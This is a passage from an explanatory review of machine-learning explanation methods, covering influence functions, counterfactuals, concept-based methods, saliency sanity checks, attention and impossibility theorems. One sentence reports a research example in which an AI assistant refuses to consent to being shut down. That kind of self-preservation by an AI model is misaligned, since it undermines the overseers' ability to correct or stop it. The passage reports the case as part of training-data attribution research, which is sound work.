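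The corrected scores add up to 1 and are never negative, so they no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. For a numerical output, the user must also decide how small a change to ignore. Checking every possible input takes too long for a complex model, so the researchers' program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. A set of features that seems sufficient may therefore fail on an input outside that sample. *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, from 2024, identifies some families of classifiers for which exact corrected scores are easier to compute.

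Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they have nothing in common. They report "essentially no correlation". This is accurate for images of handwritten digits, where the average was 0.0, and for several of the tabular datasets, but it overstates the disagreement on two small datasets, where the averages were 0.84 and about 0.70. nuSHAP took 49 seconds per digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, but was slower on several tabular datasets.

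They argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that used SHAP. Their comparison shows that the choice of definition can change which features rank highest. It involved no users, so it doesn't show which ranking would serve a doctor or a loan officer better. Marques-Silva's invited conference talk in July, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), again presented nuSHAP as the replacement.

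## How do examples, counterfactuals and concepts explain a prediction?

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all score the features of an input. Someone refused a loan may instead want to know which past customers led the bank's model to refuse people like him, or what he would have to change to be approved. Similarly, a doctor may want to know whether a network detected damaged blood vessels rather than which pixels mattered most.

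### Removing one training example

A model's weights come from its training data, so we can try to trace a prediction back to the examples behind it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. The direct test is to delete the example and train the model again, but a bank with 100,000 past loans would need 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s, estimate the result without retraining:

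change in error on z_test ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the deleted example, z_test is the case we want to explain, θ is the trained weights and n is the number of training examples. L is the model's error (loss) on one example, and the gradient ∇L lists how fast that error changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of the average training error, which measure how sharply that error curves around the trained weights. Its inverse makes the estimated change larger in directions where the other examples constrain the weights only weakly. A positive result means that deleting z would make the prediction worse, so z was helpful.

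A model with one weight, which predicts the same number for everyone, shows how accurate the estimate is. If the training data are 2, 4 and 9 and the loss is half the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 5. Deleting the 9 lowers it to 3, an actual change of −2. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the estimated change is −4/3, or about −1.33. The estimate is a third too small because the method assumes a tiny change in the data, and deleting one of three examples is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the error would be only 0.1 per cent.

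Koh and Liang tested the method by introducing a fault into training data. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's weights didn't clearly reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, each of the four remaining training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

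### Why the estimates fail in deep networks

Koh and Liang also compared their estimates with the results of retraining a small image network of about 2,600 weights, and found a correlation of 0.86. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated the comparison on larger networks. They ranked the 40 most influential training images by estimated effect and by actual effect. For the handwritten digit with the highest error, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 in a small network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers. In a test with two ImageNet photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

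The formula assumes the training error is shaped like a bowl, with the weights at the bottom. A deep network's error has many low points, so retraining can end at a different one for reasons that have little to do with the deleted example. Basu and colleagues found that the error also curves more sharply in deeper networks, which makes the estimate less accurate. For large networks, the software can only approximate the inverse of H.

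Even the true effect of removing one training image is hard to measure. When the researchers trained their ImageNet network for two more passes through the data with nothing removed, the error on one test photograph changed by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million images.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates accurately approximate the result of a procedure other than retraining. This procedure starts from the trained network and adjusts it to do worse on one example, while penalising any change in its other predictions and any large movement of its weights. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the result of this procedure, and of −0.55 to 0.45 with the result of retraining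 from scratch.

That is good enough for finding mislabelled data, where an engineer only needs a list of suspicious examples to check. It would not show whether the bank would have approved the applicant if it had never recorded a certain customer's default. The cause of the failures is also not fully settled. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still called the proposed reason unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

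### Tracing the output of language models

Until 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a model with 52 billion, using a much faster approximation of the Hessian. One of its examples is a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One described how Anglican clergy in the newly independent United States chose a bishop. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

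The contrast suggests that larger models generalise from the meaning of a text, though influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases. They searched only a fraction of the training text and studied models before fine-tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Researchers have since further reduced the computing resources needed. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) store a compressed form of each training example's gradient, which takes up to 20 times less storage than an earlier method. They report results for models of up to 70 billion parameters and up to 3.8 million training examples, which is still small compared with the text used to train a large language model from scratch. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts one copy of the model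 to make a generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks training examples by how much the error on each differs between the two copies.

Checking influence estimates is harder than computing them, because nobody can retrain a large language model thousands of times. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses a test that needs less computation on Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The researchers took the top-ranked of 99,642 training passages, trained the model on it for one more step and measured how much more likely the model became to produce the text in question. This shows the effect of seeing a passage again, which may differ from the effect of never having seen it. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens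 when researchers remove or reweight a language model's training examples. A list of influential passages is therefore better treated as a set of hypotheses about where an answer came from.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

The refused applicant probably has little use for a list of past customers, and the bank could not lawfully show him most of their records anyway. Counterfactual explanations, which grew out of the legal dispute over a right to explanation, are likely to be more useful to him. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who would have received a loan with an income of £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer solves

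min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing the desired output and d penalises distance from the original data. In practice, the software raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The weights of the model stay fixed throughout.

Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating d by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. The counterfactuals found this way tend to change only a few features, so each fits in a sentence. The researchers tested several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With an unscaled squared distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, one counterfactual required an earlier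 grade average of 8.4, far above anything in the data. With their suggested distance, the explanations for the two Black students in the sample listed a certain exam result "and you were 'white'" as the conditions for an average predicted score.

Those two explanations showed that the model depended on race. The three for white students mentioned only the exam, although they came from the same network. A counterfactual can therefore give evidence that a model uses race, but one that doesn't mention race is not evidence that the model ignores it.

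### Many answers, and some that nobody can use

Consider a simple model that computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros, and approves anyone with a score of at least 0. An applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 3 scores 8 − 9 = −1. The bank would approve him if his income rose by 0.5 (€5,000) or his debts fell by one third (about €3,300). It would also approve him if his income rose by 0.2 and his debts fell by 0.2, since that adds 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 to the score. There are infinitely many such combinations.

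The nearest counterfactual depends on how we measure distance. If we add the changes, the lower debt is nearer, because one third is less than 0.5. If incomes typically vary twice as much as debts, we divide the income change by 2 and the debt change by 1. The higher income is then nearer, at 0.25 against 0.33. Neither calculation accounts for what this applicant can do. For example, the lower debt is useless to him if his loan contract forbids early repayment.

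Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, limit the search to changes a person can make. They call this ability to change a model's decision recourse, and find the easiest route to it by solving

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is a change, A(x) is the set of changes open to this person, and +1 means approval. If the applicant can't repay early, A(x) contains only changes in income, and the solution is a rise in income of 0.5. If he also lives on a fixed pension, there is no solution, and the method proves this, whereas a search that merely fails to find a counterfactual does not rule one out. The proof works only for linear models and rules that can be written in linear form.

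Auditors can use the same calculation to assess a model across a whole population. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35, then set both to approve 10 per cent of cases. They used percentiles to measure how difficult a change is, so moving from the 20th to the 40th percentile of income has a difficulty of 0.20. For young adults, the median difficulty was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A typical young person refused by the second model would have to move past about two-thirds of the population on at least one feature.

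A list of permitted changes still doesn't account for how changing one feature affects the others. Suppose the applicant can earn more only by taking a job that requires a car, and each extra unit of income adds half a unit of debt. Each unit of income then adds 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to his score, so he needs two more units instead of 0.5. If he instead uses half of each extra unit to pay off debt, each unit adds 3.5 and he needs about 0.29. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore proposed using a causal model to predict an action's effects before checking whether the bank would approve the result.

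Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build. They also pointed out that counterfactuals can be used to check records for errors, which doesn't require a causal model. If the bank has overstated the applicant's debts by €5,000, the counterfactual shows him that he would have got the loan without the mistake. But even with a good causal model, advice on how to get the loan is reliable only if the bank is still using the same credit model when he returns.

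Counterfactuals for photographs also often explain nothing to the viewer, even when they are correct. The nearest image that changes a network's output often looks identical to the original, because the output can change in response to tiny alterations that no real photograph would contain.

### Labelling the units of a network

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tests whether individual units in convolutional networks correspond to the concepts people usually use to describe a photograph, such as lamp, fur or stripes. It uses a large collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. For each unit, the method marks the region of an image where the unit is most active and compares it with the labelled region. The overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit's region has 40 cells, the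 labelled lamp has 50 and they share 30, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. The method labels a unit "lamp" if its overlap with lamps is high enough across the collection.

With so many units and concepts, some matches could occur by chance, so Bau and colleagues tested whether random combinations of units match concepts as well as single units do. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up partly funded by DARPA's programme, concludes that single units are significantly more interpretable than expected by chance.

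A label doesn't show that the unit affected a particular prediction. The method can also miss a concept that the network spreads over many units. It misses any concept that the collection lacks, a problem researchers later tried to avoid with sparse autoencoders.

### Testing a concept with TCAV

Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked for concepts in combinations of units. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works on a trained network and lets users define a concept with their own examples. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a user would do the following:

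1. Collect some pictures of stripes and some random pictures.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The vector v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the stripes.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether moving its activations slightly along v would raise the "zebra" score.
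5. Report the share of photographs for which it would.

Step 4 uses a directional derivative, ∇h(a) · v. Here a is the photograph's activations in the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. In a layer with two units, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), the result is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so this photograph counts towards the total. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs give positive results, the TCAV score is 0.8.

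The classifier in step 3 will produce a vector even if the "concept" is a random collection of pictures. The user therefore repeats the procedure with many random sets and runs a t-test on the scores. If the scores don't differ significantly from 0.5, the user discards the concept.

In standard image networks, Kim and colleagues found the expected links, such as stripes with zebras and red with fire engines. They also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, the high-scoring concepts were signs that doctors use to diagnose it. The network often graded mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a type of small bleed or bulge in the blood vessels, more typical of moderate disease, had a strong positive effect on the network's predictions of mild disease. This gave doctors something specific to correct, which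 a heat map of the retina might not have done.

An auditor can also use TCAV to test whether the concept "woman" affects a network's prediction that someone is a doctor, an example given in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). But the result depends on the pictures used. If most of the striped examples show animals on grassland, v will point partly towards grass, and the zebra score may reflect the grass. TCAV also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

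### Forcing predictions through concepts

Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the concepts into the model. In their networks, f(g(x)), g turns an input such as a knee X-ray into scores for named concepts, such as bone spurs, and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that score and see how the prediction changes. The researchers trained the two parts independently, sequentially and jointly, and in each case the error on the final task was comparable to that of an ordinary network.

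Such models originally needed expensive concept labels for every training image. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how later versions avoid the need for these labels by using models such as CLIP, which can score how well an image matches a phrase like "bone spurs".

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose a bank's bottleneck has two concepts, "stable income" and "manageable debt", and the bank trains both parts jointly. The first part could learn to give 0.81 for stable income to applicants from one postcode and 0.80 to similar applicants from elsewhere. This difference barely affects the concept's accuracy, but f can learn to use it to identify the postcode. The bank's explanation would then mention only income and debt, even though the decision depended on the postcode. Researchers call this leakage, and *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026)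 cites at least four papers with the word in their titles.

Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied post-hoc explanation methods to the first part of such models and found a related fault. The concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, so a score for wing colour, for example, need not depend on the wing. Rounding every concept to yes or no leaves less room for leakage, but a jointly trained model can still use a yes or a no to encode something else.

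## Do these explanations report what the model computes?

Researchers can't check a saliency map directly, because they don't otherwise know which pixels the network relied on. Since 2018, they have therefore tested explanations indirectly, mostly by damaging the model or the input and checking what changes. Several popular methods failed these tests, but some of the tests were also flawed.

### Networks with random weights

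Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers erases what it has learned, so any explanation of the network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of a network trained on ImageNet in 17 steps, from the output layer back to the layer nearest the pixels. After each step, they recomputed the saliency maps and measured their similarity to the originals.

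Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' maps together, failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Such a map can't help an engineer find a fault in the trained network, since an untrained network would produce much the same map.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After the researchers randomised the top layers, the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive had almost nothing in common with the original. But when they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after several steps of randomisation. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

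In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks could not learn what a handwritten zero looks like, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to explaining diagnoses from CT scans. An explanation that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

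The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" can easily assume that the outline is why the network chose that label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation test and found that DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP also respond to the weights.

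### Faults in the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted the principle but thought the choice of images had distorted the results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so an untrained network's map may highlight it for that reason alone. The correct map for the trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps can match even if the method works.

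They therefore designed tasks with known correct maps. In one task, each image showed a picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, next to a picture from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, and both pictures when it was untrained. Guided backpropagation therefore passed the test, although the evidence is mainly example maps rather than scores over many images. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be so easy to pass that it cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

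Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found two further problems. First, the test favours noisy maps. They proved that maps whose pixels are uncorrelated score almost perfectly on one of the main similarity measures, so a method that produced random speckle would pass. This gives gradient maps, which are speckled, an unfair advantage.

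The second problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whatever its weights. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's output past the next few layers. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

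Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done much worse than both in the randomisation test. Binder helped to invent LRP, so he had an interest in this result, but the proof about noise doesn't depend on it. Passing the randomisation test shows very little, although failing it is still a reason for suspicion.

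### Removing pixels and retraining

Blurring pixels, like covering them, may lower the score only because the altered image looks unnatural. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a network that classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the information was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

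Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), accounts for this. They use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed the 12 useless features.

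Hooker and colleagues then compared explanation methods on photographs of everyday objects, food and birds. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge detector, even when combined with SmoothGrad. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much they vary. The researchers could not fully explain why these two did better, but noted that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

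*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises a related objection to the ROAR benchmark, which is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, removing exactly the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. The version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) presented at a 2026 workshop reports that ROAR and a related benchmark, ROAD, persistently favour blurry maps.

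*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a smaller experiment that is consistent with this, applying ROAR to small colour photographs. With DeepSHAP, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, scored among the best. When the researchers smoothed their own method's maps, its score rose to about the same level.

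A deeper limit, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged, is that the retrained network is not the one they set out to explain. Suppose the bank's network relies on postcodes, but income carries the same information. If the bank deletes the postcodes and retrains, the new network uses income instead and loses no accuracy. ROAR would then suggest that postcodes were unimportant, even though they had decided every refusal. The benchmark shows which inputs contain information about the answer, but the original network may have used different ones.

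### Is attention an explanation?

Language researchers had a similar dispute about attention. The models they studied read a text in both directions and turn each word into a row of numbers. An attention layer gives each word a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average of these rows. Many papers printed the weights as a heat map over the text to show which words had produced the prediction.

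Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for a heat map of attention weights to be faithful. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

To test the first condition, they compared the ranking of words by weight with their ranking by gradient, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across seven text-classification tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 in a simpler model that processes each word separately. The results were similar when they ranked words by the effect of deleting each one instead of by gradient.

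For the second, they left the rest of the model alone and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They also searched for the most different set of weights that would keep the output almost the same, and found one that emphasised "was" instead. There were exceptions, such as hospital records showing that a patient had diabetes, where a few words were decisive and moving the attention away from them did change the prediction.

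Jain and Wallace suspected the cause was that, by the time the model assigns the weights, the numbers for each word also contain information about the words around it. The numbers for "was" may already reflect "waste", so the model can give weight to either word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same result.

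In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced the model to weight all words equally. This hardly affected its performance on two news tasks, so they set those tasks aside, because attention weights can't explain much if the model doesn't need attention. They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. For records of patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between runs, which made the different weights that Jain and Wallace had found seem less remarkable.

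They then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the weights differed from the original's less than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours. The table shows this model's F1 scores, which measure classification performance, with 1 being perfect.

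| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original weights than with any it could learn itself. The alternative weights were just as good for the anaemia task but much worse for the other three, so for those three they were not equally good explanations.

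The two teams disagreed mainly about what an explanation has to do. For Jain and Wallace, a heat map that highlights "waste" is misleading if one that highlights "was" fits the prediction equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted only "an explanation; not the explanation", and thought the weights useful if they carry real information about which words matter. Their table shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task but, as with ROAR, it doesn't show that the original model depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard may be enough for a researcher looking for ideas about a model, but someone who has to justify a refused loan needs Jain and Wallace's stricter one.

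Later researchers modified attention to make its weights more faithful. Others, according to *Order in the Court* (2021), asked why attention was needed as an explanation when saliency methods already existed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports a later view that the answer depends heavily on the language task. Both 2019 papers drew their main conclusions from recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, so their results don't automatically apply to the transformers used in today's language models.

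### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about conflicting explanations, and 84 per cent had encountered them in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) summarises their argument that methods often differ on how much each feature mattered, and that users choosing between them have little concrete evidence about which to trust.

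Moshkovitz and colleagues asked survey respondents how they had evaluated their explanations, allowing more than one answer. Comparison with expert knowledge was reported by 44.1 per cent, sanity checks by 38.2 per cent and numerical measures by 35.3 per cent. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge favours the one that seems most plausible. If a network detects a disease from a hospital's watermark on the X-ray, a doctor choosing between two maps would probably reject the one that highlights the watermark, even though that map correctly shows what the network used.

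Explanations that disagree can both be correct. In the earlier loan example, an applicant's debts can count for or against him depending on the baseline. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, which would make the explanations easier to use but would not guarantee that they are correct.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

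The tests so far have examined one method at a time, on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline (or average baseline) output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

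Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, measured in tens of thousands of euros. At the first bank, the score is 0.2 times income. At the second, it rises by 0.5 per unit up to an income of 4, then falls by 1 per unit. An applicant with an income of 5 scores 1 at both banks, and someone with no income scores 0 at both. With zero income as the baseline, any complete method must therefore give income an attribution of 1 at both banks. But if the applicant's income rises to 6, his score rises to 1.2 at the first bank and falls to 0 at the second. He can't tell from the attribution which bank he is dealing with. Linearity extends the example to models with more features, because a feature that the model adds separately doesn't affect the attribution for income.

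The theorem concerns questions about what a model does near one input, when a single feature changes by at most some amount δ and the others stay fixed. The user wants to decide between two possible behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls with income. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
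- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that show either behaviour inside that range and are piecewise linear, meaning made of straight segments, outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the probability that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Each is the value for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing. The proof shows that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

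This is a worst-case result, and real trained networks might avoid the bad cases. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image test was harsh, though, because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, and few people read a heat map one pixel at a time.

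Users can still learn some things about a model despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods describe its behaviour correctly. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Users can also skip attribution and run the model many times on altered inputs. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model reacts to a watermark of ten pixels. This check never gives a false positive and detects a real effect more than 90 per cent of the time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so the check would not work for a whole photograph.

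When features are correlated, scores for individual features can fail even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves this for models that depend on just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers rankings of features rather than scores. It proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated and different models fit the data equally well. Suppose a bank's data include two nearly identical measures of income. One training run may produce a model that relies on the first measure, and the next may produce one that relies on the second. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it isn't stable. The bank could declare the two measures tied, but then the ranking isn't complete, because it doesn't put every pair of features in order. Lean, a program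 that verifies each logical step, checked the proof. This rules out errors in the reasoning, but the assumptions may still not fit a particular bank's model.

### Which claims survive

Some claims about feature attribution are true by definition. A gradient is the slope of the output at the input, and integrated gradients and SHAP divide the difference between the output and a baseline output among the features. Users who want these quantities can rely on the scores if they know the baseline and the computed approximation is accurate. The claims that fail are inferences from the scores, such as that the refused applicant should increase whatever has a positive score. He would do better to ask the bank to change one entry in his application and run the model again. With a dozen columns, the bank could test every one-entry change in a moment.

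A convincing heat map is also poor evidence that a network works as intended, since edge detectors can produce one too. Adebayo and colleagues cite two studies showing that explanations can be manipulated. This risk matters most when the organisation supplying the explanation benefits from a reassuring one.

Researchers can still use attributions to decide what to test. In LIME's explanations, a classifier of messages about religion appeared to rely on words in the headers. Ribeiro and colleagues then trained another version without many of those words, and it was more accurate on web pages. This result is stronger evidence than LIME's explanations that the headers had misled the classifier, but without LIME the researchers might not have known which words to remove.

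## What did DARPA's programme build and find?

Some tests, such as randomising a network's weights, compare an explanation with the model. DARPA's teams also tested whether explanations helped people, often by asking them to predict what a system would do. The teams produced new explanation methods, a few clear gains in understanding and several findings that look weaker given how they were obtained.

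### Eleven teams and their designs

Universities led seven of the eleven development teams, and companies or research institutes led the other four. The table summarises the designs that Gunning and Aha described after the first phase began.

| Lead organisation | System | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Deep networks, some with a second network that explains the first | Highlighted images and text, chosen partly to suit the user's beliefs |
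| Charles River Analytics | A causal model built by experimenting on a trained network | A narrative about causes |
| UCLA | Graphs that break a scene or task into its parts | A dialogue about parts, causes and goals |
| Oregon State | Programs that leave some choices to reinforcement learning | Charts and text for people testing the system |
| PARC | Neural networks linked to a model of human thinking | A map that divides a drone's flight into segments |
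| Carnegie Mellon | Reinforcement learning | Descriptions of behaviour drawn from logs |
| SRI International | Networks that answer questions about images and films | Written reasons with visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Networks with units matched to concepts such as "wheel" | Statements, pictures, past cases and rejected alternatives |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models | Several related explanations, which users can correct |
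| Texas A&M | Simple models trained to imitate deep ones | Heat maps and groups of topics |
| Rutgers | Any of several kinds of model | A few well-chosen training examples |

Most designs kept a deep network and added something to explain it. For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory prepared a template that the teams used to design their own experiments.

The twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, helped write that template. Its measures separate an explanation's "goodness", judged against criteria set in advance, from the satisfaction users report. The bank's false letter about late payments might satisfy an applicant but fail a criterion such as accuracy. The rest of its measures matched Gunning's. The team also thought that users could judge when to doubt a network only after exploring difficult cases for themselves, including ways of fooling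 it.

### RISE and its two scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explained image classifiers by hiding random parts of a picture. They worked at Boston University, which belonged to the Berkeley team. Like LIME, RISE needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't divide the picture into superpixels first. It works as follows:

1. Draw a grid of seven by seven cells and make each cell visible or hidden with equal probability.
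2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, blending the edges between cells, and crop it at a random position.
3. Darken the hidden parts of the picture and record the classifier's score for the class in question.
4. Repeat this with thousands of grids. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.
5. Give each pixel the average score of the pictures in which it was visible.

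As a formula, the importance of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ [1 / (E[M] × N)] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the picture, Mᵢ is one of the N masks and f is the classifier's score. Mᵢ(λ) runs from 0, where the mask hides pixel λ, to 1, where it leaves the pixel fully visible. ⊙ means multiplying the picture by the mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average visibility, one half.

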